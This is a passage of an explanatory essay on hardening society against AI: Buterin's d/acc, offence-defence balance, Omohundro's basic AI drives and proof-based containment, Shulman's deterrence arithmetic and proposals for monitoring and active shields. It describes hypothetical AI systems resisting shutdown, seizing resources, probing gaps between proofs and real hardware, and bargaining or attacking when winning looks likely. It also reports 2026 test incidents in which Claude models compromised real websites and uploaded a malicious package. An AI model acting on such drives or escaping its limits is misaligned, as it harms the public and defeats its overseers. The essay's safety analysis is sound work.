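# Defensive acceleration and earlier proposals to harden infrastructure against AI

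## What it means to harden a society against AI

Hardening means changing computers, buildings, institutions or habits so that attacks on them fail or do less damage, whoever the attacker is. If an AI developer worries that a model might break into a hospital's computers, it can shape the model's goals by training it not to try. The hospital can harden itself by patching its software, requiring a physical key at every login and keeping copies of its patient records offline, so that a break-in fails or does little damage however the developer trained the model.

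Defensive acceleration (d/acc) is a programme for hardening a whole society. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, set it out in *My techno-optimism* (2023), which argues for speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. The worry about AI behind it is older. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable AI systems would seek resources and resist shutdown by default, because such subgoals (his "basic AI drives") serve almost any final goal. He later called for infrastructure that could withstand those systems.

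*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper therefore urges societies to reduce the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. It presents this as a complement to work on the AI systems themselves. It probably can't replace that work, since even a hospital with excellent backups has reason to care how an AI model behaves.

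### Fire doors, bicycle locks and vaccines

A building code is a familiar case of hardening. A rule that every stairwell must have fire doors protects tenants whether a fire starts by arson or by accident, so inspectors don't need to predict the cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international survey of the evidence on AI risks, uses the wider word "resilience" for the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Hardening is mostly the resisting and absorbing part. The report's examples include screening of synthetic DNA orders and response plans for cyberattacks. According to the report, current efforts are uneven and largely untested, and there is little concrete evidence on how well most of them work in an AI context.

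Whether a hardening measure is worth its price depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much money and effort a successful attack takes compared with protecting the target. Suppose a thief can cut a $60 bicycle lock with $20 bolt cutters. The thief has the advantage, but it shifts to the owner if a different $60 lock takes a $400 grinder and several noisy minutes to cut. The bicycle is still not completely safe, because any lock can be broken with enough time and the right tools.

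The idea comes from the study of war. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, quote an older definition by the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, under which the balance is 3:1 if a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million in defence. They point out that this assumes $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million, and that there is no general reason why it should be. They also object that the definition treats success as all or nothing, which fits poorly with, say, a cyberattack that knocks out part of a power grid.

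Their replacement starts from a function F(A, D), the degree of success that an attacker who invests A can expect against a defender who invests D. Fix some level of success S that would satisfy the attacker. The balance is then

R(D) = D ÷ (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S).

In the example above, R is one third, and a higher value means an easier attack. R depends on D, so the balance can change just because everyone spends more. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a border wall. A wall that covers half the border is worth much less than half of a complete one, since the attacker can concentrate on the gap. France's Maginot Line, a string of fortifications, had such a gap along the Belgian border in 1940, and cost was apparently a significant reason. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple models of invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, higher spending by both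 sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, once the defender has covered most of the places an attack could come from.

This result is encouraging for defenders who can afford to get past the first stage. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that it matters only if companies invest in defence. If a defender spends nothing, an attacker can gain an advantage with some spending.

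Writers also use "offence-defence balance" to mean different things. Some mean the likelihood that states will attack each other, while others mean the amount of damage or the difficulty of an attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that a single definition is probably neither feasible nor desirable, and that the goal in any case is to push the balance further towards defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise tie each balance to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. A bare claim that "AI favours attackers" is therefore not very informative. For example, a bank defending its accounts against criminals faces a very different balance from a city defending its air against a new virus.

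Differential technological development is a policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*. He argues that somebody will probably develop a technology with large commercial potential even if it is banned, but governments and funders can still influence how fast it arrives and what arrives before it. In biotechnology, he would promote research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

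The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages. Chinese sources document inoculation against smallpox from 1549. If vaccines had come first, he argues, the New World would have escaped its massive pandemics.

Differential technological development is broader than hardening. Sandberg separates safety technologies, which modify the dangerous thing itself, from defensive technologies, which reduce the damage it does. The electronic locks that the United States began fitting to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s are a safety technology because they modify the weapon. He counts seat belts and crumple zones as defensive because they do not change the basic technology of driving. For AI, the protective technology he wants to speed up is alignment, the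 design of systems whose own motivations are safe. A funder who pays for alignment research ahead of more capable models is therefore practising differential technological development without hardening society.

### Intruders without malice

A society can harden its systems against AI without a theory of how the AI thinks, just as a householder can fit a lock without a theory of how burglars think. Three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 are a good example. In each, a Claude model broke into real systems during a security test. The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, which required the model to get into another machine on the network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. When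 their search led them to real systems, they treated these as part of the exercise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in the first incident, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website, which Claude Opus 4.7 compromised.

How much blame the models deserve is a matter of interpretation. In September Anthropic called their actions misaligned. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, though there was clear evidence that it was on the real internet. It still took offensive actions after researchers edited the transcript to make this clearer. But the models never strayed from trying to solve the exercise.

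Axios reports that the models relied on basic techniques, including exploiting weak passwords and unauthenticated endpoints (server addresses that answer requests without checking who is asking). Fixing those weaknesses closes the same route to a confused model and a human thief, so the difference between them hardly matters to the website's owner. Those fixes would not have helped in the second incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. A public repository accepts work from strangers by design, so packages have to be checked after they are uploaded and before people install them.

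The case for hardening does not depend on the most contested claim in the field, that AI systems will develop dangerous goals of their own. It assumes only that a capable system might attack something, whether because of a basic drive, a criminal's instructions or a badly configured test. Buterin writes in *My techno-optimism* that he thinks his philosophy applies well even if worries about AI turn out to be largely unfounded. Bostrom had made a similar point about disease in *Existential Risks*. Epidemiological monitoring and stocks of antidotes reduce the danger from an engineered pandemic and would also help against an ordinary epidemic.

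Hardening does not depend on an attacker's motive, but if it is to be the main protection, it must work against every dangerous kind of attack, because an attacker can pick the weakest place. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) grants that defensive technologies might limit both deliberate misuse and a loss of control over AI by constraining the harm any attacker can do. The paper is still pessimistic, because it does not expect these technologies to be effective enough in all the relevant domains, though it says the approach may avoid some of the risks. Hardening also does little against insiders, such as an AI system that already has a company's passwords because the company gave them to it.

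### What to protect, and who holds the keys

Tenants in a block of flats with a burglary problem could each fit a better lock, or they could hire a concierge, give him a master key and put cameras in the corridors. Either plan might cut burglaries by the same amount, but the second depends on the concierge being honest and staying awake.

Proposals to defend society against AI often cover both what should be protected and who should control the protection, and people who agree on one can disagree sharply on the other. Bostrom and Buterin both want vaccines and early detection to outpace biological weapons. But Bostrom's 2002 paper also lists surveillance among the technologies worth promoting. Bostrom counts an advance that helps attack and defence equally as a gain if "responsible" countries make it, since it adds to their superiority over potential enemies. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin wants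 technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". He proposes decentralised defence, which many independent people and bodies run so that no single one can switch it off or abuse it.

His main argument is that the centre is often a source of risk. He cites the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air, and the possibility that the pandemic began with government-funded research. He also thinks that the two questions, though separate, affect each other. Small self-governing communities can survive where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, but when defence is hard, people end up ruled by whoever is strongest.

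An obvious objection to relying on many independent defenders is that they leave gaps. If some tenants never buy a lock and burglars can reach the other flats through theirs, the burglars can bypass everyone else's locks, much as the German army bypassed the Maginot Line. A central authority could fix this by requiring every tenant to have a lock. The seriousness of the problem depends on the domain. One household's air filter does some good even if the neighbours have none, whereas one careless supplier can let an intruder into hundreds of firms.

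The table below shows roughly where the main proposals stand on both questions. Besides those already named, it includes a 2017 proposal by Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann, and Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom's hypothesis is that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance become far stronger. The last entry is Plan C, which Buterin and the writer Scott Alexander argued over in late 2026.

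| Proposal | Date | What to protect | Who controls the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, differential technological development | 2002 | Any threatened domain | Mainly responsible states |
| Omohundro, secure infrastructure | 2007–2014 | Infrastructure | Not settled |
| Peterson, Miller and Duettmann | 2017 | Several domains | Many parties |
| Bostrom, vulnerable world hypothesis | 2019 | Civilisation as a whole | Central authorities |
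| Buterin, d/acc | 2023 | Four domains | Many parties |
| Buterin, liability for hacked equipment | 2025 | Computing and biological infrastructure | Owners and operators |
| Buterin, hardware pause | 2025 | Society as a whole | International bodies |
| Plan C | 2026 | Society as a whole | One trusted leader |

### What would count as inheritance

These proposals are similar enough that the later ones may derive from the earlier ones. A later author could have cited an earlier one, or the same people or institutions could link the proposals. Each author could also have reached the same argument independently, in which case the proposals are similar but none derives from another.

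Citations are the easiest evidence to check, but they can mislead about where an idea began. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin credits his core idea to the literature of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and points to a 2022 exposition by Oxford researchers. This is almost certainly *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022). But the idea dates from 2002, and even Sandberg, a co-author of the Oxford paper, traces its first statement to a book that Bostrom published in 2014.

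Personal connections are weaker evidence of borrowing, because they show only that an idea could have spread. Sandberg and Allan Dafoe, another co-author of the 2022 paper, both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford. Bostrom had presented an early version of *Existential Risks* in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Peterson had co-founded.

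Independent discovery is common in technology, and Sandberg notes that several inventors sometimes arrive together because "the time is right". People can surely reach the same argument independently too. He credits the Mohists, a school in ancient China, with perhaps the earliest attempt to blunt one technology by spreading another. They taught siege defence to threatened cities in the hope of making aggressive war impractical. Someone could think of this strategy without having read the Mohists. Independence would also be some evidence for the idea, since two people who reach a conclusion separately support it better than one person who reaches it and another who reads it.

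The link between Omohundro and Buterin is hard to classify under this scheme. *My techno-optimism* explains the danger of AI by "instrumental convergence", the idea that a superintelligent system with any of a very wide class of goals would find it useful to consume resources and ensure its own safety. This is essentially Omohundro's argument, but the passage does not mention him. Buterin says such arguments had already survived more than a decade of scrutiny, so he was plainly not inventing this one, but he could easily have learned it from someone other than Omohundro.

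## Omohundro's proposals to secure infrastructure, 2007 to 2014

Omohundro's usual example of a dangerous AI system is a robot that plays chess. Its only goal is to win as many games as it can against good opponents, and its builders have told it nothing about people, money or electricity. He argues that a sufficiently capable chess robot would stop its owner from unplugging it, break into other people's computers and steal. If he is right, a bank can't identify the AI systems that threaten it by looking at what they were built to do.

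### From winning at chess to resisting the off switch

Omohundro takes his model of a capable system from economics. A rational agent has a utility function, which gives every possible future a number for how much the agent prefers it, and probabilities for the possible results of each action. It takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the futures that action could lead to, weighted by their probabilities. For the chess robot, the utility of a future can be the number of games it wins in that future.

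Omohundro, in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, and the other excerpts that he posted with it in February 2013, gives the exact rule. At each of N time steps the system receives a sensation S and takes an action A. At step t it should take the action that maximises

Σ U(S₁, …, S_N) × P(S₁, …, S_N | A₁, …, A_N).

The sum runs over every series of sensations that could still follow, U is the utility of the whole series, and P is its probability given the actions. With s possible sensations and a possible actions at each of N time steps, a direct calculation takes about N × sᴺ × aᴺ operations. This comes to 10²¹ when all three numbers are ten, so real systems can only approximate the rule. Omohundro thinks sufficiently powerful approximations would show the same tendencies.

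Omohundro argues that a system would behave this way even if nobody programmed a utility function into it, because departures from the rule waste resources. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, describes an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It drives in circles and burns petrol without ending up better off. A system that can rewrite itself would look for such flaws and remove them, including those no rival has exploited yet, whereas evolution removes only flaws that have actually harmed an animal. As an example of a flaw evolution left in place, Omohundro recalls a bird that attacked its reflection in a shiny car bumper for hours and came back every day for a month.

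Philosophers, including Bales in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, have since re-examined this step, which may be stronger than the argument needs. An agent with circular preferences could notice that it was back in Palo Alto and stop driving, without becoming rational in every other respect. The chess example assumes much less. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, relies only on the observation that a robot can't play chess while it is off, so a robot whose goal is good chess should try to stay on. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily follows this logic, although people in some of his audiences stood up red in the face to object.

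Here is an example of the self-protection drive with invented numbers. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if its owner switches it off. Disabling the off switch is certain to work but takes as long as winning ten games, so the robot can expect 990 wins if it does this. If there is a 2% chance that the owner will use the switch, the robot can expect only 980 wins by leaving it alone, so even this small risk is enough to make it act. If the owner keeps trying to switch it off, the robot has a reason to kill him, since nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

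The robot would also have reason to toughen its body, store copies of its data in several places and secure its software against intruders. A careful hospital takes the same measures. Omohundro thus first describes hardening as something an AI system does for itself.

The other drives follow in the same way. More computing power would improve the robot's chess, and money would buy computing power, chess books and tutors. The robot has a reason to acquire both, and no reason to prefer earning money to robbing a bank. Copies of the robot could win additional games, and losing one would matter less while others were running. How strongly the robot is drawn to copy itself depends on whether its goal counts the games that copies win. Playing checkers as well would leave less time for chess, so the robot would resist an owner who tried to broaden its goals.

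Goal preservation has exceptions. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) credits one to Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk. A system might add a taste for revenge to its utility function and then reveal the change, because a credible threat to retaliate at any cost can deter an attacker.

Omohundro calls these tendencies drives because a system will act on them unless something in its goals counteracts them. In an article that his company, Self-Aware Systems, posted in January 2012, he explained that it is hard to counteract them one at a time. Suppose the chess robot has learned to rob people at cash machines. Its designers could give it a revulsion to standing within ten feet of a cash machine, but then it might rob people from ten feet away. If they teach it that stealing money is wrong, it might steal something else, and if they teach it not to use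 force, it might hire somebody who will.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length, to remove their reason to resist shutdown. A chess robot trained this way would prefer ten wins to five in a year of play, but would have no preference between a future that ends after one year and one that ends after two. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It would not give up ten games to disable its off switch, because disabling it would only make a longer future more likely.

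The drives are also only one part of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini separate the claim that AI systems might seek power from the claims that they might obtain it, that this could be catastrophic, and that people might build and deploy such systems anyway. Thornley's proposal addresses the first claim, while hardening infrastructure makes power harder to obtain even for systems that seek it.

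### When the call for hardening appears

Omohundro described the drives about four years before he called for infrastructure that could withstand them. At the Singularity Summit in September 2007, he discussed how AI systems could defend themselves against each other, and called the balance between offence and defence a critical question that people were only beginning to understand. His example was "energy encryption", in which a weak system scrambles its stored energy and holds the only key. If a stronger system attacks, the weak one destroys the key, so the stronger one does better by trading.

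Omohundro's Stanford lecture of October 2007, posted alongside *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), opened with a list of software disasters and ended with AI systems' drives to preserve themselves and acquire resources. The lecture contains both halves of the later argument, but he did not connect them. He blamed the disasters on human programmers and proposed software that writes provably correct code. To address the drives, he proposed building human values into AI systems from the beginning.

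In a November 2007 talk to the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, Omohundro argued that even a psychopathic agent will behave if society reliably punishes it by more than it hopes to gain. He thought people would not be powerful enough to punish advanced AI systems, so other AI systems would have to do it, under something like a constitution. This proposal relies on policing AI systems rather than making their targets harder to attack.

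The papers from this period have the same emphasis. The abstract of the 2007 paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, identifies the design of the first systems and the social context around them as ways to influence outcomes. According to its abstract, the 2008 paper closes with a discussion of how to design intelligent technology. Neither abstract mentions vulnerable infrastructure. The March 2008 talk ends with a call to build AI systems very carefully.

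In July 2011, Omohundro explicitly called for more secure infrastructure in an interview posted by Self-Aware Systems. He described the existing computing and communications infrastructure as "incredibly insecure" and said that one of the first jobs for safe AI systems would be to help design a better one. In *Design Principles for a Safe and Beneficial AGI Infrastructure*, the abstract of a conference talk that summer, he expected the new infrastructure to include a global "immune system" against accidents and malicious systems.

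The immune system resembles the "active shield" that the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler proposed in 1986 to detect and stop attacks by dangerous technology. Omohundro knew Drexler's work. He used Drexler's designs for tiny computers and factories in his Stanford and Foresight talks, and Drexler interrupted him at Stanford to say that he was overstating what one of the machines could do. Omohundro could have borrowed the idea, but his 2011 abstracts do not mention active shields.

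Omohundro (2012), in *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, presented the full programme at a conference that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute sponsored. He posted long excerpts from the written version in February 2013, and a journal published the paper in 2014. The publisher's press release was titled *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?* and quoted his warning that most simple utility functions cause harmful behaviour. Omohundro (2014), in *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest*, reported that the paper had become the journal's most downloaded, but that most of the coverage dwelt on the dangers and only some of it on his approach to safety.

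### Software failures and proofs

The case for weak infrastructure begins with accidents. Omohundro (2013), in *Today’s infrastructure is vulnerable*, describes three of them:

- In 1996 a $500 million Ariane 5 rocket exploded shortly after take-off, because its software tried to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit space.
- In 2000 a cancer institute in Panama City gave 28 patients too much radiation after software miscalculated their doses. At least eight of them died.
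- In 2003 a blackout cut power to 50 million people in North America and cost $6 billion. He traces it to a race condition in an alarm system, a bug that appears only when two processes happen to run in an unlucky order.

Nobody was attacking any of these systems. Omohundro inferred that software that fails this badly by accident will do worse against an adversary, and that AI systems might find subtler holes than human attackers do. He expected "enormous damage" if AI systems with uncontrolled drives had access to the internet of 2013. The Claude models that broke into real systems in 2026 did not need to find such subtle holes.

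Omohundro also doubts that more careful programmers would solve the problem. In the Stanford lecture, he recalls that fifteen researchers and graduate students had examined a snippet of about 30 lines of code over six months before anyone noticed a race condition in it. After that, he no longer wanted people to judge whether code is correct.

His alternative is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program or chip meets a written specification, within a stated model of how it runs. A specification might require that a program never use more than ten gigabytes of memory. Engineers describe the chip and the programming language mathematically, then prove that no possible run of the program breaks the rule, whereas tests cover only the runs that somebody thought to try.

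In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, Omohundro (2013) proposes that early AI systems come with proofs that they obey four limits. Each system would run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably in specified conditions, and limit its self-improvement so that later versions keep the same limits. A chess robot with these limits could not copy itself to a stranger's computer or rent more processors with stolen money. As a fallback, each system should shut itself down if anything in its surroundings falls outside narrow bounds.

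The obvious weakness of such a proof is that it applies to a mathematical description of the machine, and a system with a motive to escape would look for places where the real machine differs from that description. Omohundro gives an example from cryptography. Two virtual machines on one computer are supposed to be separate, but researchers had shown that one could extract the other's decryption key from traces in a part of the processor that they shared. A proof that treated the machines as separate would not have covered this attack.

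His other example is from Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system. Thompson described how to doctor a compiler, the program that turns readable source code into machine instructions, to insert a backdoor into Unix. The doctored compiler would also insert the same trick into new compilers. The backdoor would remain even if the source code of both Unix and the compiler were flawless and proven correct. Omohundro concludes that engineers need proofs at every level of a system. At the bottom they can rely on proof checkers, which are short enough for people to inspect directly.

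Omohundro also wants the system's own goals to favour its limits, so that it isn't searching for a way round them. He does not trust goals alone, because a system that aims to obey might fail to find an action that does, or might understand the limit differently from its designers. The proof does not rely on the system's understanding, and the goals give the system less reason to look for flaws in the model behind the proof.

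Even then, certainty is available only for abstract programs. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a real computer's memory, so the most an engineer can offer is a very low probability of failure. Redundancy helps. The Univac I, an early vacuum-tube computer, had two arithmetic units that performed every calculation so that it could compare the results. Omohundro expects high confidence to be much harder to reach for a robot in the street than for a program that only computes. (He and others returned to this programme a decade later, in work on provably safe AI.)

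### Seven kinds of harmful system

Proofs about AI systems restrain only the systems whose builders use them. Omohundro (2013), in *Some simple systems would be very harmful*, therefore considers systems built without such proofs and sorts them into seven kinds, in order of increasing harm.

| Kind | What makes it harmful |
|---|---|
| Sloppy | Its designers meant it to be safe but made mistakes |
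| Simplistic | Its goal is harmless but has harmful consequences that nobody intended |
| Greedy | It gains utility by controlling as much matter and energy as possible |
| Destructive | It gains utility by using up energy as fast as possible |
| Murderous | It gains utility by destroying other systems |
| Sadistic | It gains utility by thwarting other systems' goals |
| Sadoprolific | It gains utility by creating other systems and thwarting their goals |

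The chess robot is an example of the simplistic kind. Omohundro worried that the kinds towards the bottom of the table would be easy to make, even though it is hard to see who would want one. Once designs for powerful systems are widely available, a malicious person would need to change only the utility function. For example, a system that gains utility whenever other systems achieve their goals becomes sadistic if somebody puts a minus sign in front of that term.

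The edit would be less simple in a current language model, because no single line of code specifies its goals. But anyone with the model's trained parameters can still train it further towards a bad goal, so the point about wide availability doesn't depend on explicit utility functions.

Omohundro lists three stages at which society can stop a harmful system. It can prevent anyone from creating the system, detect and stop it early in its deployment, or stop it after it has gained significant resources. He compares such systems to forest fires, which are fairly easy to put out early but extremely hard to contain once they have spread.

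### What an enforcer would need

Omohundro reasons that a safe system is at a disadvantage in a fight with a harmful one, because the harmful system has no safety limits to respect and so can act more aggressively and use its resources more efficiently. For example, if a safe system uses a fifth of its computing power to check that it is within its limits, it needs 125 units of hardware to do the work that a harmful system does with 100.

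That only achieves parity, but an enforcer has to win. Omohundro thinks that an attacker with a large enough multiple of a defender's resources can win by sending a strong enough force against each small part of the defender. Below that multiple, a defender with enough matter and energy to defend itself at all can hold out for a long time against a stronger attacker. It would probably spread itself out to do so, although a compact system computes more efficiently.

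Omohundro does not say how many times a harmful system's capacity an enforcer needs to defeat it, only that it will be important to find out. In an invented example where the multiple is three, defeating a harmful system with 10 units takes 30 units of useful capacity, or 37.5 units of hardware if the enforcer loses a fifth to safety checks. If the harmful system doubles in size every month and the enforcer starts three months late, it needs 300 units of hardware. The example shows why he emphasizes catching harmful systems early.

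The multiple measures the offence-defence balance when the enforcer is the attacker. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's notation, a multiple of three means that R is one third. Easy defence can therefore both help and hurt Omohundro's plan. If a town can hold out against an AI system with twice the town's resources, a harmful AI system can probably hold out against an enforcer with twice the harmful system's resources.

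An enforcer with three times the resources of any harmful system could also conflict with what Omohundro said in his 2007 Foresight talk, that society must limit how large any single entity can become so that none can take over everything. A coalition might solve this if each member stayed below the limit but their combined resources exceeded the required multiple. Omohundro admired the United States Constitution for dividing power between branches of government, so he might well have preferred a coalition. But it is unclear from the 2013 excerpts who would belong to the enforcing body or command it.

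### The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy

Omohundro thinks the infrastructure he wants is too complicated for people to design unaided. They would probably need help from powerful AI systems, which might themselves be dangerous. He therefore proposes the Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy, in which limited, provably safe AI systems design and check more powerful successors. He compares this to building a stone arch, which is stable when finished but collapses when half-built. Ancient builders therefore laid the stones over a wooden form and removed it once the arch was complete.

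In his 2011 slides, Omohundro proposes building AI systems in stages. The first systems, which he calls S₁, have provable limits and run on ordinary hardware. People use them to design a "social contract" for AI systems, utility functions that reflect human values, and the global immune system. They also use S₁ to design new hardware that is easier to describe mathematically than existing chips, which were not designed for this. The next systems, S₂, run on the new hardware. They have fewer restrictions than S₁ but stronger guarantees, and people use them to improve all the designs and to build S₃.

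In the 2012 article, Self-Aware Systems suggested how an early system's goals could support its limits. The system might place a low value on resources from outside a fixed pool and a high value on shutting down gracefully when told to. It might also require human approval before any change to itself.

The strategy is attractive because work can start before anyone decides what human values are or proves anything about a superintelligent system. But later systems could inherit mistakes from earlier ones. If S₁ helps write the specification for S₂ and misses a danger, that danger can remain even if the proof about S₂ is valid. Thompson's compiler is a fair analogy. A short proof checker doesn't help here, because it checks the proof and not whether the engineers proved the right thing.

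Competition is probably the bigger problem. Under the scaffolding strategy, developers would stay with limited systems until the proofs are ready, but a developer who doesn't wait can finish first. Omohundro argued in 2013 that military and economic pressure would produce very powerful autonomous systems "within the next decade or so", because whoever lets a machine decide without waiting for a person can act faster. In the 2011 interview he said he would prefer slow, careful development to rapid development, but the strategy includes no method for achieving this.

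### Pervasive surveillance with provable privacy

Omohundro expects harmful systems to become more destructive as robotics, biotechnology and nanotechnology spread. He writes that this suggests a need for "pervasive surveillance" to catch such systems early, and that society must balance this surveillance against the desire for freedom.

He hopes that intelligent systems can make the choice less stark, since they might detect precisely specified classes of dangerous behaviour while provably keeping everything else private. He gives no design, but one can imagine a monitor inside a machine that makes DNA, which compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and sends an alarm if there is a match. Engineers could prove that the monitor's software never sends anything else, so a laboratory's ordinary work would stay secret even from the people who run the monitor.

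How well this protects privacy depends on the list. Whoever writes it decides what counts as dangerous, and a government could add political pamphlets. A precise list also misses new dangers, so there will be pressure to make its categories vaguer and wider. In 2007 Omohundro had already asked his Foresight audience how to reconcile safety with privacy, and worried that a protected nature reserve might become a haven for somebody building biological weapons. He was inclined to allow any thought and restrict only actions.

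### When an attack pays

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the case for the drives leading to conflict is much stronger for an AI system that is sure of winning than for one with a plausible but uncertain chance. The uncertain system is less likely to succeed, and it also has less reason to attack, because attacking means giving up whatever it could have gained through cooperation.

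Suppose victory is worth 100 to the system, cooperation 60 and defeat 0. If p is its chance of success, an attack is worth 100p, which exceeds 60 only when p is above 60%. With other values, an attack pays when

p > (cooperation − defeat) ÷ (victory − defeat).

To prevent a conflict, hardening therefore only has to make an attack worth less to the system than cooperating. If weak infrastructure gives the system a 70% chance of winning, an attack is worth 70 and the system attacks. If hardening lowers the chance to 50%, an attack is worth 50 and the system cooperates, even though the defenders would still lose half the time in an open conflict. Hardening that cuts the chance from 95% to 65% deters nothing in this example, although it would save some of the defenders.

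Other measures besides hardening can also deter an attack. Shulman suggests building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what a system would gain from cooperating and from a successful attack. The table applies the formula to these and some other cases, again with invented values.

| Case | Victory | Cooperation | Defeat | Attack pays above |
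|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| People offer better terms | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| The system is cheap to satisfy | 100 | 95 | 0 | 95% |
| Punishment makes defeat worse | 100 | 60 | −100 | 80% |
| Nobody traces a failed attack | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| Cooperation offers the system nothing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Shulman's later abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, builds on Omohundro's drives and also proposes making AI systems risk-averse, so that they prefer a guaranteed share of resources to a gamble on all of them. If the values in the starting example are amounts of resources, and the system cares about the square root of the amount, victory is worth 10 and cooperation about 7.7, so the system would prefer to attack only if its chance of victory were above 77%.

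Omohundro's view in 2013 was close to Shulman's. He thought peaceful negotiation would be much more likely if the enforcers were strong enough to win a war. But he doubted that negotiation would work on the worst systems, which have no positive goals to bargain for. He passed on a suggestion from Bostrom that even a destructive system might accept a deal if it were unsure of surviving. The two sides would replace themselves with a new system that protects one zone and destroys things outside it. Omohundro considered the transition very dangerous for both sides, with many opportunities for deception. Each would need strong assurance that the other would keep the agreement, a problem he later approached through smart contracts.

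Shulman's argument has limits. An AI system with a 40% chance of success today could cooperate while it gathers resources and attack when the chance reaches 70%, as one would expect from the acquisition drive. Defenders would have to keep improving to hold the chance down. The calculation also assumes that a failed attack leaves the attacker worse off. That is reasonable for an open war, but a failed password guess usually has no consequences, so an attacker can try thousands of times. Against such attacks, hardening has to work by keeping the attacker out.

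Deterrence also requires the AI system to understand its situation. The Claude models in the 2026 incidents mistook their real targets for part of an exercise, so they had no reason to weigh victory against cooperation.

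## Distributed watchers or universal surveillance: proposals of 2017 and 2019

Omohundro accepted that society might need pervasive surveillance to catch harmful AI systems early, but he left open who would run it, and later authors gave very different answers. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017) propose many watchers that also watch each other. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asks what it would take to stop every individual on Earth from destroying a city, and describes a surveillance device that everybody would wear around the neck.

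### A shield without a general

The 2017 proposal builds on the "active shield", Drexler's term in *Engines of Creation* (1986) for any automated or semi-automated system "designed to protect without threatening". His example is a space-based defence against nuclear missiles. It detects about a thousand missiles taking off, classifies the launch as an apparent first strike, and tries to destroy them. It fires only at massive flights of missiles, so its builders can't use it to attack or to blockade space. They could also make it unable to tell the two sides apart. No general would command it from day to day. Drexler compares it to a sea or a mountain range, which gives each side some protection against the other.

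Drexler wanted the democracies to build the shield and write its rules. He thought a balance of power would not last, because with self-replicating machines or advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal". He therefore argued that the democracies should keep their technological lead and use it to develop shields. They could reassure other countries by letting them inspect the designs, or by inviting the Soviet Union to take part.

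Peterson and colleagues keep the idea of a shield but don't want a leading power to own it. Each watcher looks for attacks and for misbehaviour by the other watchers. If one malfunctions, the others immediately take physical action against it. The watchers hold an effective monopoly of force only as a group. Anyone could check the design, and all parties would have to switch the system on at the same time.

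Peterson and colleagues describe a system that might be stable once everyone has it, but they offer no safe way to introduce it. Engineers can probably simulate advanced nanotechnology well before they can build it, which gives them time to design a shield. But one side might be ready to build before the others and decide to attack. Even if nobody wants a war, each side has a reason to strike first if it fears that another will. Peterson and colleagues see "no simple answer to this challenge".

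### Three kinds of monitoring

Inspectors can spot a nuclear weapons programme from its large and distinctive facilities, some of them visible from space. A shield against biological weapons would have to detect a few people misusing ordinary equipment in a small laboratory. Peterson and colleagues think this would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state. They cite Omohundro's 2014 paper for the difficulty of finding an acceptable level of monitoring, not for the basic AI drives or his call to secure infrastructure. The citation shows that they knew his work, but it is weak evidence that their programme came from it.

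They distinguish three kinds of monitoring:

- **Top-down.** An authority watches everyone else. They expect this to lead to abuse.
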